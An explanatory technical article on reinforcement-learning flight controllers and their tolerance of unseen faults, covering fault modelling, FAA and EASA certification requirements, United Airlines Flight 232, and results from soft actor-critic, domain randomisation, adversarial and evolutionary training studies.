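# Reinforcement-learning flight control under faults never seen in training: design, testing and certification

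## What a flight controller does and what a fault changes

Reinforcement-learning flight control uses a program that has learned to fly an aircraft by trial and error, usually in a simulator, instead of following rules that engineers wrote by hand. Like any flight controller, the program takes in measurements of the aircraft's motion many times a second and sends commands to the control surfaces, the hinged panels on the wings and tail that steer the aircraft. Researchers are interested in learned controllers largely because of faults. A fault is a change in a component, a sensor or the structure that alters how the aircraft responds or what the controller measures. A learned controller can keep an aircraft flying after some faults that never occurred in its training, and lose control after others. It is hard to tell in advance which will happen, because engineers can't test a fault they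 haven't thought of.

### Surfaces, axes and loops

An aeroplane rotates about three axes. The elevator, on the back edge of the horizontal tail, controls pitch, which raises or lowers the nose. The ailerons, near the wingtips, move in opposite directions to control roll, which tips one wing down. The rudder, on the fin, controls yaw, which swings the nose left or right. The axes affect one another, which engineers call coupling. A banked aircraft turns, and it sinks unless the elevator raises the nose a little. The rudder causes some roll as well as yaw. Coupling matters for faults because a working surface can sometimes make up for a broken one.

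Engineers usually build the controller in layers, or loops. The inner loop controls fast motion. It compares the rotation rates and the attitude (the pitch and roll angles) with their desired values and moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference. The outer loop controls slower quantities, such as altitude, by adjusting the inner loop's desired values. If the aircraft is 50 metres too low, the outer loop raises the desired pitch angle, and the inner loop moves the surfaces to reach it.

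### Gain scheduling

How hard a surface pushes depends on the air flowing over it. For an elevator deflection δ, the pitching moment is roughly

M = ½ρV² · S · c · C · δ

where ρ is the air density, V the airspeed, S the wing area, c the average width of the wing from front to back, and C a coefficient that depends on the aircraft's shape. Everything in front of δ is the control effectiveness, meaning how much moment (or acceleration) a given deflection produces. At twice the airspeed it is four times as large.

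A simple controller multiplies the error by a number, the gain, to get a deflection. A gain that gives a crisp response on a slow approach could make the same aircraft oscillate at high speed, so engineers use gain scheduling. They choose a set of flight conditions and tune a linear controller for each, and the computer switches between the controllers as speed and altitude change. In *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control*, Dally and van Kampen (2022) write that flight automation has relied on gain scheduling until now, and that its weakness is that it needs known dynamics.

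The schedule picks gains by speed and altitude and takes C in the formula as given. A broken tail changes C, but the computer goes on using gains for an intact aircraft. More detailed modelling is of limited help, because accurate aircraft models are expensive to develop and often fail to carry over to unknown faults, as Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia (2026) points out in *Uncertainty-Aware Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology.

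Ordinary feedback gives some protection against faults. If the elevator has lost half its effect, the pitch error lasts longer, and a controller that keeps adding deflection while an error remains will eventually add enough. This works as long as the elevator can deflect further and the aircraft still responds in the expected direction without too much delay.

### Two conventional answers to a fault

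One way to handle faults is to use a single controller robust enough to work without diagnosing them, an approach called passive fault tolerance. The designer sets out a range of possible changes, such as any loss of elevator effectiveness up to half, and looks for gains that keep the aircraft stable across the whole range. This avoids the delay of diagnosis and the risk of a wrong one. The drawback is worse performance on the healthy aircraft, because gains chosen to be acceptable across the whole range are seldom the best for any particular condition.

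Active fault tolerance detects a fault, identifies it and reconfigures the controller. Typically the software runs a model of the healthy aircraft alongside the real one. When a measurement such as roll rate differs from the model's prediction by more than a set threshold, the software declares a fault, identifies the one that best explains the mismatch, and switches to a control law that suits it. An aircraft with a jammed aileron might then use the spoilers, the panels on top of the wing, to roll. This approach can handle faults too severe for one compromise setting. But diagnosis takes time, during which the aircraft flies with the wrong controller. The threshold is also hard to set, because turbulence triggers false alarms if it is too low and the software misses real faults if it is too high.

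Both approaches depend on what the designers foresaw. A passive design is assured only for the range of changes they specified. An active design can identify only the faults they described and switch only to the remedies they prepared. Designers can reduce this dependence by having the software estimate control effectiveness in flight instead of choosing from a list of faults, but they still have to decide which quantities to estimate. If the fault is elsewhere, such as in a drifting sensor, the software may attribute it to a weak elevator and correct for the wrong thing.

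### Reinforcement learning in one control task

Dally and van Kampen's controller for a simulated Cessna Citation 500 business jet has the two loops described above, both learned. The inner loop receives a state 100 times a second. The state consists of nine numbers: the errors in pitch, roll and sideslip (how far the aircraft is travelling sideways relative to its nose), the current commands to the three surfaces, and the three rotation rates. The loop returns an action, which is a small change to each of the three commands. The policy is the learned function that turns measurements into commands, here a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units.

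After each step the simulator returns a reward, one number that scores the result. Written out with its weights, it amounts to

r = −⅓ [ min(1, |pitch error| / 30°) + min(1, |roll error| / 30°) + min(1, |sideslip error| / 7.5°) ]

Perfect tracking scores 0 and the worst possible step scores −1. Dally and van Kampen chose the weights by trial and error, and made sideslip count four times as much because it is usually small. The reward covers only tracking and has no term for faults. Once an error exceeds its cap, a larger error does not lower the reward any further.

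A reward judges a single step, but the effect of an elevator movement takes time to appear. Training therefore also fits a critic, a second network that estimates the rewards still to come if the controller takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a hundred steps a second, a reward one second ahead counts a little over a third as much as an immediate one, so the estimate depends mostly on rewards in the next few seconds of flight. Training then shifts the policy towards actions that the critic rates more highly, and the cycle repeats.

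All training took place in simulation, on a healthy aircraft. The inner loop trained for 500 episodes of 20 seconds, a million steps or less than three hours of flying. The outer loop then trained on top of it for another million steps. That stage was unstable, with sharp drops in performance even near the end, and Dally and van Kampen repeated the training until they had a satisfactory policy. On the healthy aircraft, the resulting policy tracked a climbing turn at 40 degrees of bank with a normalised mean absolute error (nMAE) of 2.64%. The nMAE, a common measure in the field, is the average tracking error as a percentage of a reference range.

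They then froze the parameters, making it a fixed policy, which is one whose parameters do not change in flight. They tested it on six faults, including a rudder stuck at 15 degrees and cargo that slides to the back of the cabin. The aircraft stayed stable in all six but did not always follow its targets closely. With the stuck rudder, it flew with a roll error of about 15 degrees.

All six were unseen faults, meaning faults that did not occur in the data or simulations used for training. They were also held-out faults, a narrower category, because the researchers knew about them, could simulate them, and kept them out of training to use as tests. Success on a held-out fault is evidence that a policy can cope with a fault that is new to it, but it is much less clear whether the policy would cope with a fault that nobody has anticipated. A passive design at least has a written range of faults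 that it is meant to tolerate. A network trained only on a healthy aircraft has no such range, so only testing can show the limits of its tolerance.

For comparison, Dally and van Kampen also trained a separate inner-loop policy on each faulty aircraft. With the stuck rudder, pitch and roll tracking returned almost to normal, partly because the retrained policy's task no longer included controlling the rudder or tracking sideslip. With ice on the wings, however, the retrained policy held altitude less well than the one trained without ice, apparently because the iced aircraft was harder to learn to fly. They did not count these runs as evidence of fault tolerance, since engineers seldom have a simulation of the failed aircraft to train on.

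The alternative to a fixed policy is online adaptation, in which the controller's parameters keep changing in flight in response to measured behaviour. Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia describes the trade-off between the two. A fixed policy can only generalise from past experience and may fail when something unforeseen happens. A policy that learns in flight can adjust to changes in the aircraft, but it learns by trying actions out, and on a damaged aircraft a bad trial may cause a crash. Hybrid designs train the policy first and then refine it in flight.

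### How often aircraft lose control

Papers in this field tend to open with accident statistics, which vary with the years covered and with whether they count accidents or deaths. The main source is the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents over 370 airlines. IATA's *Loss of Control In-flight* defines loss of control in flight as accidents in which the crew could not maintain control and the aircraft departed from its intended path beyond recovery. According to IATA's safety report for 2025, these made up more than 37 percent of fatal accidents in commercial aviation over the past decade.

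Such accidents are rare but very often fatal. IATA counted 31 of them among 490 accidents of all kinds from 2015 to 2024. Twenty-seven of the 31 were fatal, making up 41 percent of the decade's 66 fatal accidents and causing 995 of its 1,825 deaths on board.

IATA (2026) reported in March that there were none in 2025, for only the second time after 2020. That count may rise, because four of the year's eight fatal accidents, with 279 of the 394 deaths on board, are classed as "Other End State". IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) uses that class for accidents still under investigation as well as those that fit nowhere else. The Air India crash at Ahmedabad is one of the four.

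The 37 percent is not the share of fatal accidents that a fault-tolerant controller could prevent. Failure of the flight controls is one of many contributing factors that IATA lists for loss of control, along with thunderstorms, fatigue and crews mishandling a sound aircraft. The category also leaves out some faults. In November 2025 a UPS freighter crashed on take-off at Louisville, Kentucky, after cracks formed in the part that held an engine pylon to the wing, and IATA classed the accident as in-flight damage rather than loss of control.

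### United Airlines Flight 232

On 19 July 1989 a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Denver to Chicago when the fan disk of its tail engine broke apart. A fatigue crack had been growing in the disk from a flaw that dated from its manufacture. The fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems, and on a DC-10 those systems power every flight control. Designers had protected the hydraulics against engine debris, but, as the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990) explains, this debris spread in a pattern and with an energy beyond that protection. (The NTSB, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents in the United States.)

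Partway through the engine shutdown checklist, the flight engineer saw that hydraulic pressure and quantity both read zero. The aircraft was already in a descending right turn, and moving the controls had no effect. An emergency generator and backup pump did not restore pressure or control. The crew had a checklist for a failed engine and a pump for lost pressure, but they had to work out the rest of their response themselves.

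The captain reduced thrust on the left engine, and the wings came level. An off-duty DC-10 instructor came forward from first class and took the two remaining throttles, one in each hand because the engines needed different settings. For about half an hour, the crew used unequal thrust in place of the ailerons and rudder, and changed total thrust to control pitch as well as they could. The aircraft kept pulling to the right. It reached the runway at Sioux City, Iowa, at about 215 knots, sinking at 1,620 feet a minute, and in the last hundred feet the nose and the right wing dropped. The crash killed 111 of the 296 people on board, and another died of injuries a month later. The NTSB judged that the crew's performance "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations".

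Engineers call a fault recoverable if some sequence of control inputs still keeps the aircraft within safe limits. Flight 232 is hard to classify because the throttles gave the crew enough control to reach an airport but not enough to land safely that day.

Dally and van Kampen's controller could not have learned the crew's solution, however long it trained, because it cannot command unequal thrust. It moves only the elevator, ailerons and rudder, while a separate automatic throttle holds the airspeed. A designer could add the two throttles to its actions and train it with the hydraulics dead, but would do so only after thinking of the loss of all three hydraulic systems at once. What would count as evidence that a learned controller would cope with the next fault of this kind, one that is on no list?

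## Listing the faults and setting the requirement

Before testing starts, engineers have to decide which faults a controller must survive, how severe they are, and what the aircraft must still be able to do afterwards. Without these decisions, no test can settle whether the controller "survives faults". The decisions also limit what engineers can conclude from a test about a fault like the one on Flight 232, for which the crew had no checklist.

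### Faults as changes to the equations of motion

A simulator can only apply a fault that someone has written as a change to its equations. For small movements around steady flight, those equations reduce to

ẋ = A·x + B·δ

where x lists the quantities that describe the motion, such as sideslip and roll rate, and ẋ is how fast they are changing. The numbers in A describe how the aircraft responds to its own motion. The fin, for example, turns the nose back towards the oncoming air. B holds the control effectiveness of each surface, and δ lists the surface deflections. The controller sends commands u, and on a healthy aircraft δ = u after a short lag. It receives measurements y, and with healthy sensors y is very close to x.

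| Fault | Change to the equations | Case that Dally and van Kampen simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced effectiveness | A factor k between 0 and 1 multiplies the surface's entries in B | Ailerons at k = 0.3 |
| Jam | δ stays at one angle, whatever u is | Rudder at −15° |
| Limited travel | δ follows u only between narrower limits | Elevator held to ±2.5° instead of −20.05° to 14.90° |
| Reversed response | k is negative | None |
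| Delay | δ now equals u some time ago | None |
| Sensor bias | y = x + a constant error | Ordinary bias and noise from a research aircraft's sensors |
| Shifted centre of gravity | A changes, mainly in pitch | 0.25 m backwards |
| Icing | Maximum lift falls and drag rises | Maximum lift down 30%, drag coefficient up 0.06 |
| Structural loss | A and B both change | Partial loss of the horizontal tail |

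The short equation is only a rough model of icing, which does much of its harm near the stall, where the wing can produce no more lift. Simulators use fuller equations there.

Some of these models oversimplify the faults they are named after. To model the damaged tail, Dally and van Kampen cut the elevator's effect on lift, drag and pitching moment by 70%, along with the natural damping of pitch motion. The policy quadrupled its elevator deflection and kept the aircraft stable, though with large pitch and altitude errors. Roll and yaw hardly changed because the model altered only pitch quantities. Real damage may affect only one side of the tail, and may also shift the centre of gravity or cut a hydraulic line.

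The agencies that certify aircraft in the United States and Europe, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), also list faults. The FAA's *Control Systems—General* (2024) and EASA's *CS 25.671 General* (2020) give the same six types of flight-control failure: a jam, a surface that ignores commands, a surface that oscillates, restricted travel, a runaway (a surface that moves without a command), and stiff controls. Both agencies add that the list is not exhaustive. They treat reversed response separately, as a result of incorrect assembly. Where incorrect assembly could have a major effect or worse, EASA normally accepts only a design that makes it physically impossible.

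The six types describe effects, and each can have many causes. A jam may come from a corroded bearing, a loose object, ice or a seized actuator (the device that moves the surface), but the controller faces the same stuck surface each time. So a cause that nobody thought of may still produce an effect that the team has modelled. This is probably the best reason to think we can learn something about unlisted faults by testing listed ones. The reasoning doesn't apply when the effect is also new, as the loss of all the control surfaces was for the crew of Flight 232.

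### Three degrees of "unseen"

Unseen faults differ greatly in what a team can learn about them. For example, suppose a team trains a policy with aileron effectiveness k drawn at random between 0.5 and 1. A test at 0.63 uses a value the policy has probably never trained on, but it has trained on many close to it. A test at 0.3 is outside the trained range. No value of k describes a worn linkage that ignores small commands and then jumps, and if the team has no model of this fault, it will be absent from both the training and the tests.

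Inside the trained range, the team can draw test values at random and use the share of successful flights to estimate how often the policy would succeed across that range. Showing that the policy meets a very demanding target takes a very large number of flights. The estimate applies in service only if real faults fall within the range about as often as the team assumed.

Outside the trained range, a successful test shows only that the policy can handle the value tested. To extend the claim to other values, the team needs a physical reason to expect gradual change, or a series of tests at increasing severity that finds where the policy fails. Dally and van Kampen trained only on a healthy aircraft, so their trained range for effectiveness was the single value k = 1, and they tested one value per fault. With 70% of the aileron effectiveness gone, the policy more than doubled its aileron deflections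 and tracked the roll target almost as well as before. That result doesn't establish how it would perform with 90% gone. The cargo shift they tested may be close to a limit, because even a policy retrained with the centre of gravity 0.25 metres further back suffered sudden pitch-ups. Dally and van Kampen took these as a sign of instability if the centre of gravity moved back any further.

Combinations of faults are easy to overlook. A policy may have trained on weak ailerons in some flights and jammed rudders in others. A flight with both faults is then outside its training, even if each fault alone is well within the range it trained on.

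Designers have to describe a fault before they can hold it out, so held-out faults can test new values on either side of the limit but can't sample faults that are missing from the model. Designers can get closer to testing unforeseen faults by holding out a whole kind of fault, for example by training on weak surfaces and testing on jams. Dally and van Kampen's stuck rudder was a test of this sort, and it is better evidence than one more value of k would be. But engineers can only hold out the kinds of fault they can imagine and simulate, and there is no reason to think that other kinds resemble these. A policy's 95% survival rate on held-out faults therefore doesn't mean that it has a 95% chance of surviving an unforeseen one.

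### Failure conditions and the one-in-a-billion target

Regulators limit how often failure conditions may occur. A failure condition is the effect of one or more failures on the aircraft and the people in it, given the phase of flight and the weather. Its severity depends partly on the controller. For example, a stuck rudder may be a nuisance with one controller and fatal with another.

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule for airliners and other large aeroplanes that took effect on 26 September 2024, defines three serious classes of failure condition. A major condition significantly reduces safety margins or significantly increases the crew's workload. A hazardous one greatly reduces safety margins, leaves the crew too overloaded to be reliable, or seriously injures or kills a small number of other people. A catastrophic one kills several people, usually with the loss of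 the aircraft.

The worse the effect of a failure condition, the rarer the condition must be. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, which gives guidance on meeting the rule, puts the upper limits at about one in 100,000 flight hours for a major condition, one in 10 million for a hazardous one and one in a billion (10⁻⁹) for a catastrophic one. Regulators call that last level "extremely improbable". No single failure may cause a catastrophe, and failures that share a cause also count as one.

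According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the overall aim is less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, which gives the limit of one in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years logs 90 million hours. Over that time, a failure condition exactly at the limit has about a 9% chance of happening even once.

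The division assumes that someone has listed the 100 conditions. A condition missing from the list adds nothing to the calculated total, however often it occurs in service. The FAA regards a purely numerical argument as generally insufficient to show that a condition is extremely improbable, and its design principles include safety margins for "undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions".

A learned controller is hard to fit into this scheme. Engineers can measure an actuator's failure rate, but a policy can mishandle a damaged aircraft even when nothing in the computer has broken. In the FAA's terms, this mistake is a development error, which regulators control through planned checks on requirements, design and implementation. The worst-case severity still applies, and Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024), in *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*,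 give attitude control their highest rating for safety-criticality.

### The rules on jammed controls

The United States and Europe also have similarly worded rules specifically for flight controls. The manufacturer must show, by analysis, test or both, that the aircraft can keep flying and land safely after any single failure in the flight controls. The same applies to any combination of failures, unless the manufacturer can show that the combination is extremely improbable. Manufacturers normally can't show that for the loss of two hydraulic systems, so the aircraft has to survive it. Flight 232 lost three hydraulic systems because an engine disk burst, and the FAA covers engine bursts in separate rules, outside the one-in-a-billion requirement.

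The manufacturer must assume that something physically jams a control surface or pilot control, even if such a jam is extremely improbable. The rule covers jams at any "normally encountered" position, so the manufacturer does not have to assume the worst angle. The NTSB had recommended covering positions up to full deflection, unless the manufacturer could show that such a jam was extremely improbable.

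Both agencies accept a definition of "normally encountered" as the range of deflections expected in 1,000 random flights. The FAA's review of aircraft in service found that control surfaces jam about once in every 1 million to 10 million flight hours. If only about one jam in a thousand happens outside the range, the chance of such a jam is roughly one in a billion or less per flight hour. EASA cautions that the jam rate is meant to justify the definition and that manufacturers should not base a probability argument on it.

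A manufacturer without suitable flight data can work out the jam angles from standard manoeuvres. For the ailerons in flight, the limit is the deflection that sustains a roll rate of 12 degrees a second, but no more than half of full control input. For the rudder on take-off, it is the deflection needed in a steady 15-knot crosswind. Whether a 15-degree rudder jam falls within the rule therefore depends on the aircraft, so a team that picks 15 degrees as a round number may test more or less than the rule requires.

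A further condition is that, once a surface has jammed, the chance of other failures preventing a safe landing must be no more than 1 in 1,000. This matters for a learned controller if the aircraft depends on it to survive the jam. Suppose the computer that runs the controller fails without warning once in 100,000 hours, and mechanics check it every 50 hours. Multiplying the failure rate by the longest time between checks, as the FAA advises, gives 1 in 2,000. That is half the limit, and it doesn't include the chance that the policy responds badly while the computer is working.

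The American and European texts differ in two ways. The FAA lets manufacturers leave out jams immediately before touchdown, when there is no time to recover, provided they have reduced the risk as far as practical. Airbus asked for the same exception during take-off, and the FAA refused because practical design solutions exist. EASA's rule covers every phase of flight, though its guidance allows much the same exception for landing. The second difference is in the general safety rule, where the FAA exempts these jams from the probability limits altogether. EASA's text, in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, exempts them only from the ban on single failures, so a catastrophic jam must still be extremely improbable.

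### What the aircraft must still be able to do

A pass mark for "safe flight and landing" has to be something that a test pilot or a simulator can check. EASA generally accepts that a manufacturer has shown it if the aircraft can do the following after the failure:

- hold a steady turn at 30 degrees of bank in either direction;
- roll from 30 degrees of bank on one side to 30 degrees on the other within 11 seconds;
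- push over to 0.8 g and pull up to 1.3 g, where 1 g is the load in level flight;
- flare for landing with the wings level in a 10-knot crosswind;
- stay on the runway until it stops.

There are also limits for the first moments after the failure, including a maximum bank of 90 degrees.

Research results are hard to compare with this list. Dally and van Kampen's policy flew climbing turns with the flaps and landing gear up, and they did not simulate a landing. The normalized mean absolute error (nMAE) is an average, so a short but dangerous roll might hardly affect it.

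Neither agency gives credit for manoeuvring with unequal engine thrust, although the crew may use it after the recovery to keep the aircraft flying straight. So the technique that brought Flight 232 to Sioux City would not count towards meeting the rule.

### Faults that no controller can survive

Some faults leave too little control for any pilot or program to recover the aircraft. If the requirement includes them, every controller fails it, and a crash in such a test gives no information about the policy. The requirement has to cover only recoverable faults. Identifying them means working out what the damaged aircraft can still do, whichever controller is flying it.

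The simplest method is to look for trim, the condition in which the forces and moments balance and the aircraft flies steadily. For each combination of speed, altitude and bank, engineers solve for the deflections that give a balance and check that the surfaces can reach them. The combinations that pass make up the trim envelope. The aircraft also needs some control left over to manoeuvre and cope with gusts, and it has to get safely into the envelope from wherever it was when the fault occurred. A fuller method, reachability analysis, covers this last point by computing the set of states from which some sequence of inputs brings the aircraft back into the envelope without breaking a limit on the way. The amount of computation rises steeply with the number of quantities in x.

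The trim method is simple enough to do by hand for a rudder jammed at 15 degrees. The coefficients here are illustrative and do not describe a particular aircraft. Let the rudder's yaw effectiveness be 0.10 per radian and the directional stability, the fin's tendency to turn the nose into the wind, be 0.12. The nose swings until the two balance:

0.12 × sideslip = 0.10 × 15°, so sideslip = 12.5°

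Sideslip also rolls the aircraft. With a coefficient of 0.10 for that roll and an aileron effectiveness of 0.15, the ailerons have to supply

0.15 × aileron = 0.10 × 12.5°, so aileron ≈ 8.3°

If the ailerons can move 20 degrees, they can easily counter this fault. If they also lose 70% of their effectiveness, leaving 0.045, they would need to move about 28 degrees. That exceeds their limit, so the aircraft would keep rolling. Dally and van Kampen's policy coped with a 15-degree rudder jam and a 70% aileron loss in separate tests. On these illustrative figures, no policy could use the ailerons to cope with both at once.

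The calculation neglects the rolling moment that the rudder produces, which usually opposes the roll from sideslip, so the true demand on the ailerons would be somewhat lower. Slowing down would not help in this simple model, because every term changes with airspeed in the same proportion. Unequal thrust could help by pushing the nose back towards the wind, but only if the controller can move the throttles separately.

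By the same equations, an aircraft that keeps a fraction k of its aileron effectiveness can balance a rudder jam of up to 36 × k degrees, so a 15-degree jam requires a k of at least 0.42. At that limit the ailerons are at their stop and cannot roll the aircraft any further in that direction. At k = 0.5, holding the wings level takes 16.7 of the 20 degrees of aileron travel, and the remaining 3.3 degrees have the same effect as less than 2 degrees on a healthy aircraft. That may well be too little to reverse a turn within EASA's 11 seconds.

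A team with these figures might therefore require the policy to recover from any rudder jam up to 15 degrees with at least 60% of aileron effectiveness remaining, and then to fly EASA's manoeuvres. The team would first have to check that the aircraft can physically do them. A policy can clearly pass or fail this requirement. But the boundary depends on the coefficients, which a fault may also change. If damage to the fin halved the directional stability to 0.06 with the rudder still jammed at 15 degrees, the formula would give 25 degrees of sideslip, which is too large for the simple proportions used here to be reliable. After an unlisted fault, engineers could not redraw the boundary until they knew which coefficients had changed and by how much.

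## Training one fixed policy to withstand unseen faults

If designers freeze a policy before flight, training must give it everything it needs to meet the written requirement, such as recovery from any rudder jam up to 15 degrees. The designers can choose which versions of the aircraft to simulate, how to search for a good policy, and what information the policy receives. Each choice involves an assumption about the faults they did not simulate.

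Let J(π, ξ) be the total reward that policy π earns on an aircraft with parameters ξ, such as control effectiveness, mass and the angle of a stuck surface. The simplest approach is to maximise J(π, ξ₀), where ξ₀ describes the healthy aircraft. Designers then rely on the learned feedback to push a damaged aircraft in the right direction too.

### Soft actor-critic on a healthy aircraft

Dally and van Kampen took this approach in 2022 for their simulated Citation, using an algorithm called soft actor-critic. During training, the policy's output for each control surface is a bell curve with a mean and a width, and the program draws the action at random from that curve. Training maximises

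E[ Σ γᵗ ( rₜ + η·H(sₜ) ) ], where H(s) = E[ −log π(a|s) ]

Here r is the tracking reward, γ is the discount factor, and H is the entropy, which measures how spread out the actions are in state s. The temperature η sets how much reward the policy can give up for more spread. Doubling the width of the bell curve for one action adds about 0.69 to the entropy, which at a temperature of 0.1 offsets a loss of 0.07 in reward on the same step. So the policy keeps trying different deflections where the choice hardly affects tracking, and narrows its range where a wrong deflection would lose a lot of reward.

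The program stores the last 50,000 steps, about eight minutes of flight, and learns from random batches of 256. It trains two critics, and both move their estimates of Q towards

r + γ [ min(Q₁, Q₂) − η log π(a′|s′) ]

where s′ is the next state and a′ an action drawn from the current policy. The algorithm takes the lower of the two estimates because a policy that seeks out highly rated actions will also find the ones that a critic has overrated by mistake. It then shifts the policy towards actions with a high value of min(Q₁, Q₂) − η log π, and adjusts the temperature to hold the entropy near a set level. After training, the designers remove the randomness and use the mean of each curve.

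The entropy term might help with faults, because a policy that trains with random deflections has to learn to recover from them. Dally and van Kampen say that much of their controller's fault tolerance comes from this randomness and from the neural network. But they did not train a version without the entropy term, so they can't separate its effect from that of ordinary feedback.

The policy's 2.64% error on the healthy aircraft changed little at speeds and altitudes not used in training, where it ranged from 1.95% to 3.16%. It reached 5% when the targets changed quickly. With the rudder jammed, the aircraft had steady errors of about 15 degrees in roll and about 5 degrees in pitch. It still followed its altitude target, because the outer loop raised the desired pitch angle until the aircraft climbed as required.

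Training was unreliable. Each run starts from a random seed, and different seeds give different policies. Dally and van Kampen trained 27 pairs of inner and outer loops and counted a pair as successful if its error on the healthy aircraft was below 5%. Only seven pairs (26%) passed. At that rate, a team needs about ten runs for a 95% chance of at least one success. Ten runs are practical in a simulator, but the 5% threshold was applied only to healthy flight. The fault tests don't show how the successful pairs would differ from one another with a jammed rudder.

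Training on the fault itself did no better in five of the six cases, which Dally and van Kampen attribute partly to this unreliability. In the sixth, the jammed rudder, it returned roll and pitch tracking almost to normal. The aircraft therefore still had enough control to follow its roll targets, but the fixed policy did not use it.

### Randomising faults in the simulator

Designers can instead vary the simulated aircraft during training, a method called domain randomisation. At the start of each episode the simulator draws new parameters ξ, such as an aileron effectiveness between 0.5 and 1, and training maximises the policy π's return J(π, ξ), averaged over the draws. This assumes that a real fault will resemble one of the draws.

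The cost is easy to see in a simplified example. Suppose a roll controller works best when its gain times the aileron effectiveness k equals 1, and the penalty grows with the square of the difference. For a healthy aircraft the best gain is 1. If k is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1 and the controller cannot tell which value it has, the best gain on average is

E[k] / E[k²] = 0.75 / 0.583 ≈ 1.29

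The loop is now 29% too strong on the healthy aircraft. At k = 0.5 it is 36% too weak, compared with 50% for a controller tuned only for the healthy aircraft. At k = 0.3, outside the trained range, it is 61% too weak, compared with 70%. A policy that receives its recent commands and the aircraft's responses can partly infer k, so its loop strength need not be as far off.

Experiments with small drones show a similar trade-off. *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025) reports real 12-second flights of quadcopters (drones with four rotors) controlled by racing policies. One general policy flew two quadcopters of different sizes around the track, but slightly more slowly than policies tuned for each. The tuned policies performed better as randomisation fell from 30% to 10%, but with no randomisation the drone missed the gates. *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026), about another small quadcopter,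 recommends varying mass, inertia, the motor model and thrust by 10% to 20% either way, and reports that much wider variation significantly degraded control.

Those ranges are meant to cover differences between a simulator and a real, healthy drone. Faults can cause much larger changes. For example, Dally and van Kampen removed 70% of the aileron effectiveness. A range wide enough to include that would probably reduce performance in normal flight more, unless the policy can identify the aircraft's dynamics from its measurements.

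*MAVEN* (2026) tests randomisation on a simulated 330-gram quadcopter that loses thrust on one rotor. One comparison policy trained only on the healthy drone, and another trained on thrust losses drawn from 0% to 50%. The proposed policy used meta-reinforcement learning, in which a policy trains on many versions of the aircraft so that it can adjust quickly to a new one. It completed a course with 60% of one rotor's thrust gone, although it had trained only on losses of 0% to 50%.

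However, the drone had thrust to spare. At full power its four rotors could lift 3.5 times its weight, or about 0.88 times its weight each. A rotor that has lost 60% of its thrust can still lift 0.35 times the drone's weight, and hovering requires only 0.25 times. By this rough calculation, the faulty rotor could carry its share in a hover until the loss reached about 71%. Fast turns need more thrust, so the result still extends the trained range, but along a scale that the designers had already chosen.

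### Letting an adversary choose the disturbance

Random draws seldom produce the worst combination, so adversarial training searches for it and trains the policy to maximise the lowest value of J(π, ξ) within set bounds. A second network, the adversary, changes the simulated aircraft and receives the negative of the policy's reward. Training alternates between the two networks, holding one fixed while the other improves. The designers assume that an unseen fault will be no worse than the worst disturbance within the bounds and will act through the same quantities. They have to set bounds that exclude unrecoverable faults, because the policy would learn nothing useful from them.

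Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, applied adversarial training to a simulated 4.9-kilogram aeroplane following looping paths in wind. Their adversary could alter the six coefficients that determine the aerodynamic forces and moments, within limits taken from flight data. They trained four policies against this adversary and, for comparison, four against random changes within the same limits. They then flew each policy 1,000 times against a separate adversary that had learned to disturb a conventional controller.

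| Training | Average path error | Average of the largest error in each flight |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 100 rounds | 4.76 m | 8.50 m |
| Random, 500 rounds | 4.94 m | 8.81 m |
| Adversarial, 100 rounds | 5.83 m | 10.85 m |
| Adversarial, 500 rounds | 4.21 m | 6.46 m |

The adversarial policies did best when trained for long enough, and their advantage was greatest in the worst moments of a flight. After only 100 rounds of training they did worst, probably because they were still learning against an adversary that kept changing. Every test included wind and altered coefficients, so the results don't show how adversarial training affects performance in calm air on an unaltered aircraft.

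None of the disturbances was a component fault. The adversary could imitate the steady turning moment of a stuck rudder by changing the yaw coefficient, but the simulated rudder still responded to commands, so the policy never had to fly without rudder control.

Control engineers use a related method, H-infinity control, which limits how far the worst disturbance can push the aircraft from its targets. It can also be formulated as a game between a controller and an adversary. In the Delft master's thesis *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, Pinto de Moura Leite da Cunha (2026) points out that robust designs often give up performance in normal conditions, and that the uncertainty they allow for may not include a sudden, large change. He therefore uses reinforcement learning to redesign an H-infinity controller online after the fault, which avoids the limits of a fixed policy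 but does not remove them. In a simplified pitch model of an F-16 that had lost half its elevator effectiveness, the controller settled within 15 seconds on the design an engineer would have calculated from a model of the faulty aircraft.

### Evolving a population of policies

Another approach is to search more widely for the policy. Gavra and van Kampen (2024), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, trained populations of 10 and 50 policies on the same healthy Citation model. In each generation, every policy flies several episodes, and those that earn the most reward are more likely to survive. To combine two good policies, the program trains a new network to copy whichever parent's action a critic rates more highly in each state. It also changes the networks' parameters at random, with smaller changes to those that strongly affect the commands near dangerous conditions, meaning an angle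 of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) above 11 degrees or a bank angle beyond 60 degrees.

Alongside the population, a single policy learns through an algorithm called TD3. TD3 resembles soft actor-critic, but its policy always outputs the same action for a given state, and it explores by adding noise to that action. The program regularly replaces the weakest member of the population with a copy of the TD3 policy. Gavra and van Kampen compared the best evolved policies with a TD3 policy trained alone.

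The best policy from the population of 50 had a lower average error than TD3 under five of six faults based on Dally and van Kampen's list. In their conclusion, Gavra and van Kampen call the improvement significant in all five cases, but by their own test it was significant in only four. The 6.4% advantage with a weakened elevator could have been due to chance. With the rudder jammed, TD3 tracked 6.1% better than the larger population and 16.5% better than the smaller one. They suggest that the population loses much of its variety when one control is completely blocked.

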